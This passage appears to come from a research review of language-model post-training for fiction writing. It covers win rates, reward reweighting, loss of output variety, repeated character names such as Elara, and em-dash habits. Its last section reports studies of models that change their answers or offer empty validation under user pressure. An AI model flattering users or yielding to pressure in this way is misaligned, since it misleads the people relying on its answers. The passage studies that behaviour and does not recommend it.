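| Compared with | Won (%) | Tied (%) | Lost (%) |
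|---|---|---|---|
| The same model after supervised training only | 72.4 | 10.1 | 17.5 |
| A model trained by GRPO with a scalar reward model | 66.8 | 12.3 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 |

Much of the gain seems to come from the reasoning judge. With the rest of the training unchanged, the version trained with this judge won 62.7 per cent of comparisons against the version trained with the scalar reward model.

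Li and colleagues also changed the weights of individual rewards and penalties. They multiplied the weight by 1.5 for losing stories that the policy had written with high confidence and for winning stories it had been uncertain about. They halved the weight of confident winners and left uncertain losers unchanged. The model trained this way won 58.9 per cent of comparisons against one trained with equal weights. This is some evidence that it matters which stories receive the larger penalties, but the scheme also reweighted the winners, and no run changed the penalties alone.

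The comparisons can't show a loss of variety either, because a reader who sees only one story from each model per prompt can't tell that the trained model gives the hero the same name in every story. A model could win most of these comparisons and still score badly on NoveltyBench.

### Removed or only made rare

A trained model may still be able to write something it no longer writes. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts that call for an even spread of answers. More than 94 per cent of calls produced the same option, although the models could describe the correct distribution when asked. The paper links the failure to instruction-focused post-training and finds it in the logits. On some prompts, the preferred option's logit was more than 14 above the alternative's, making that option over a million times as likely. Doubling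 the sampling temperature would halve the gap but still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1.

Changing the prompt can recover some of this variety. Schaeffer and colleagues told models, for example, to act as a poet known for startling images, or to work out what most models would write and then do something else. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to 34 or 35 per cent. However, the share of all answers they couldn't classify roughly doubled, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

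Character names provide a clearer test, because a program can count them. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and calculated the probability that two randomly chosen characters share a name:

sum of c × (c − 1) over all names / (N × (N − 1))

Here c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the total number of characters. They then split the result into names that were already overused before they intervened and names that became common afterwards. If 20 out of 100 characters are called Elara and the others all have different names, the probability is 3.8 per cent. If a ban on Elara turns all 20 into Mira, the ban appears completely successful when only Elaras are counted, but the probability is still 3.8 per cent.

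Putting lists of forbidden names in the prompt had a similar effect. The models repeated new names instead, and the share of names that appear in civil registries fell by more than half. A different procedure worked much better. The models wrote each story with blanks for the names and generated several sets of names with probabilities, and a program favoured sets whose names had appeared less often. The chance of a shared name fell from 7.3 to 0.4 per cent without any training, so the models could evidently still produce many other names.

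These were instructions, not training penalties, but a penalty on one name also shifts its probability to other outputs. A developer who trains a policy to stop writing "time heals all wounds" could check for displacement in the same way, by looking for phrases that became common only after training.

Models differ in how well they follow an instruction to avoid em dashes. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 still wrote 9.1 per 1,000 words under that instruction, while the newer GPT-5.4 wrote 0.29, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 0.19 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote none. The paper attributes such differences to post-training as a whole, including data selection and supervised examples, not to reinforcement learning alone.

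The trained models resisted pressure better in some new situations but not others. Mohsin and colleagues wrote 200 prompts in which the pressure was part of the user's story, such as a professor's opinion or the consensus of a research group. The trained Llama 3.1 changed its answers less than the original did in most of these cases. The exception was questions of opinion in which the user had a personal stake, where it did very slightly worse. On another test, the trained models gave less empty validation but were no better at challenging a user's mistaken premise. This training may therefore help least with requests for personal advice, which often combine a personal stake with a doubtful premise.

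The researchers also compared the model's token probabilities before and after training. The probabilities differed mostly at the first token of the answer, and the difference grew as the user applied more pressure. The average KL divergence was only 0.004. Training may therefore have mainly changed how the model begins its reply, and much of the old behaviour may return if the reply begins differently. A direct test would be to start the answer with words of agreement and let the trained model continue.
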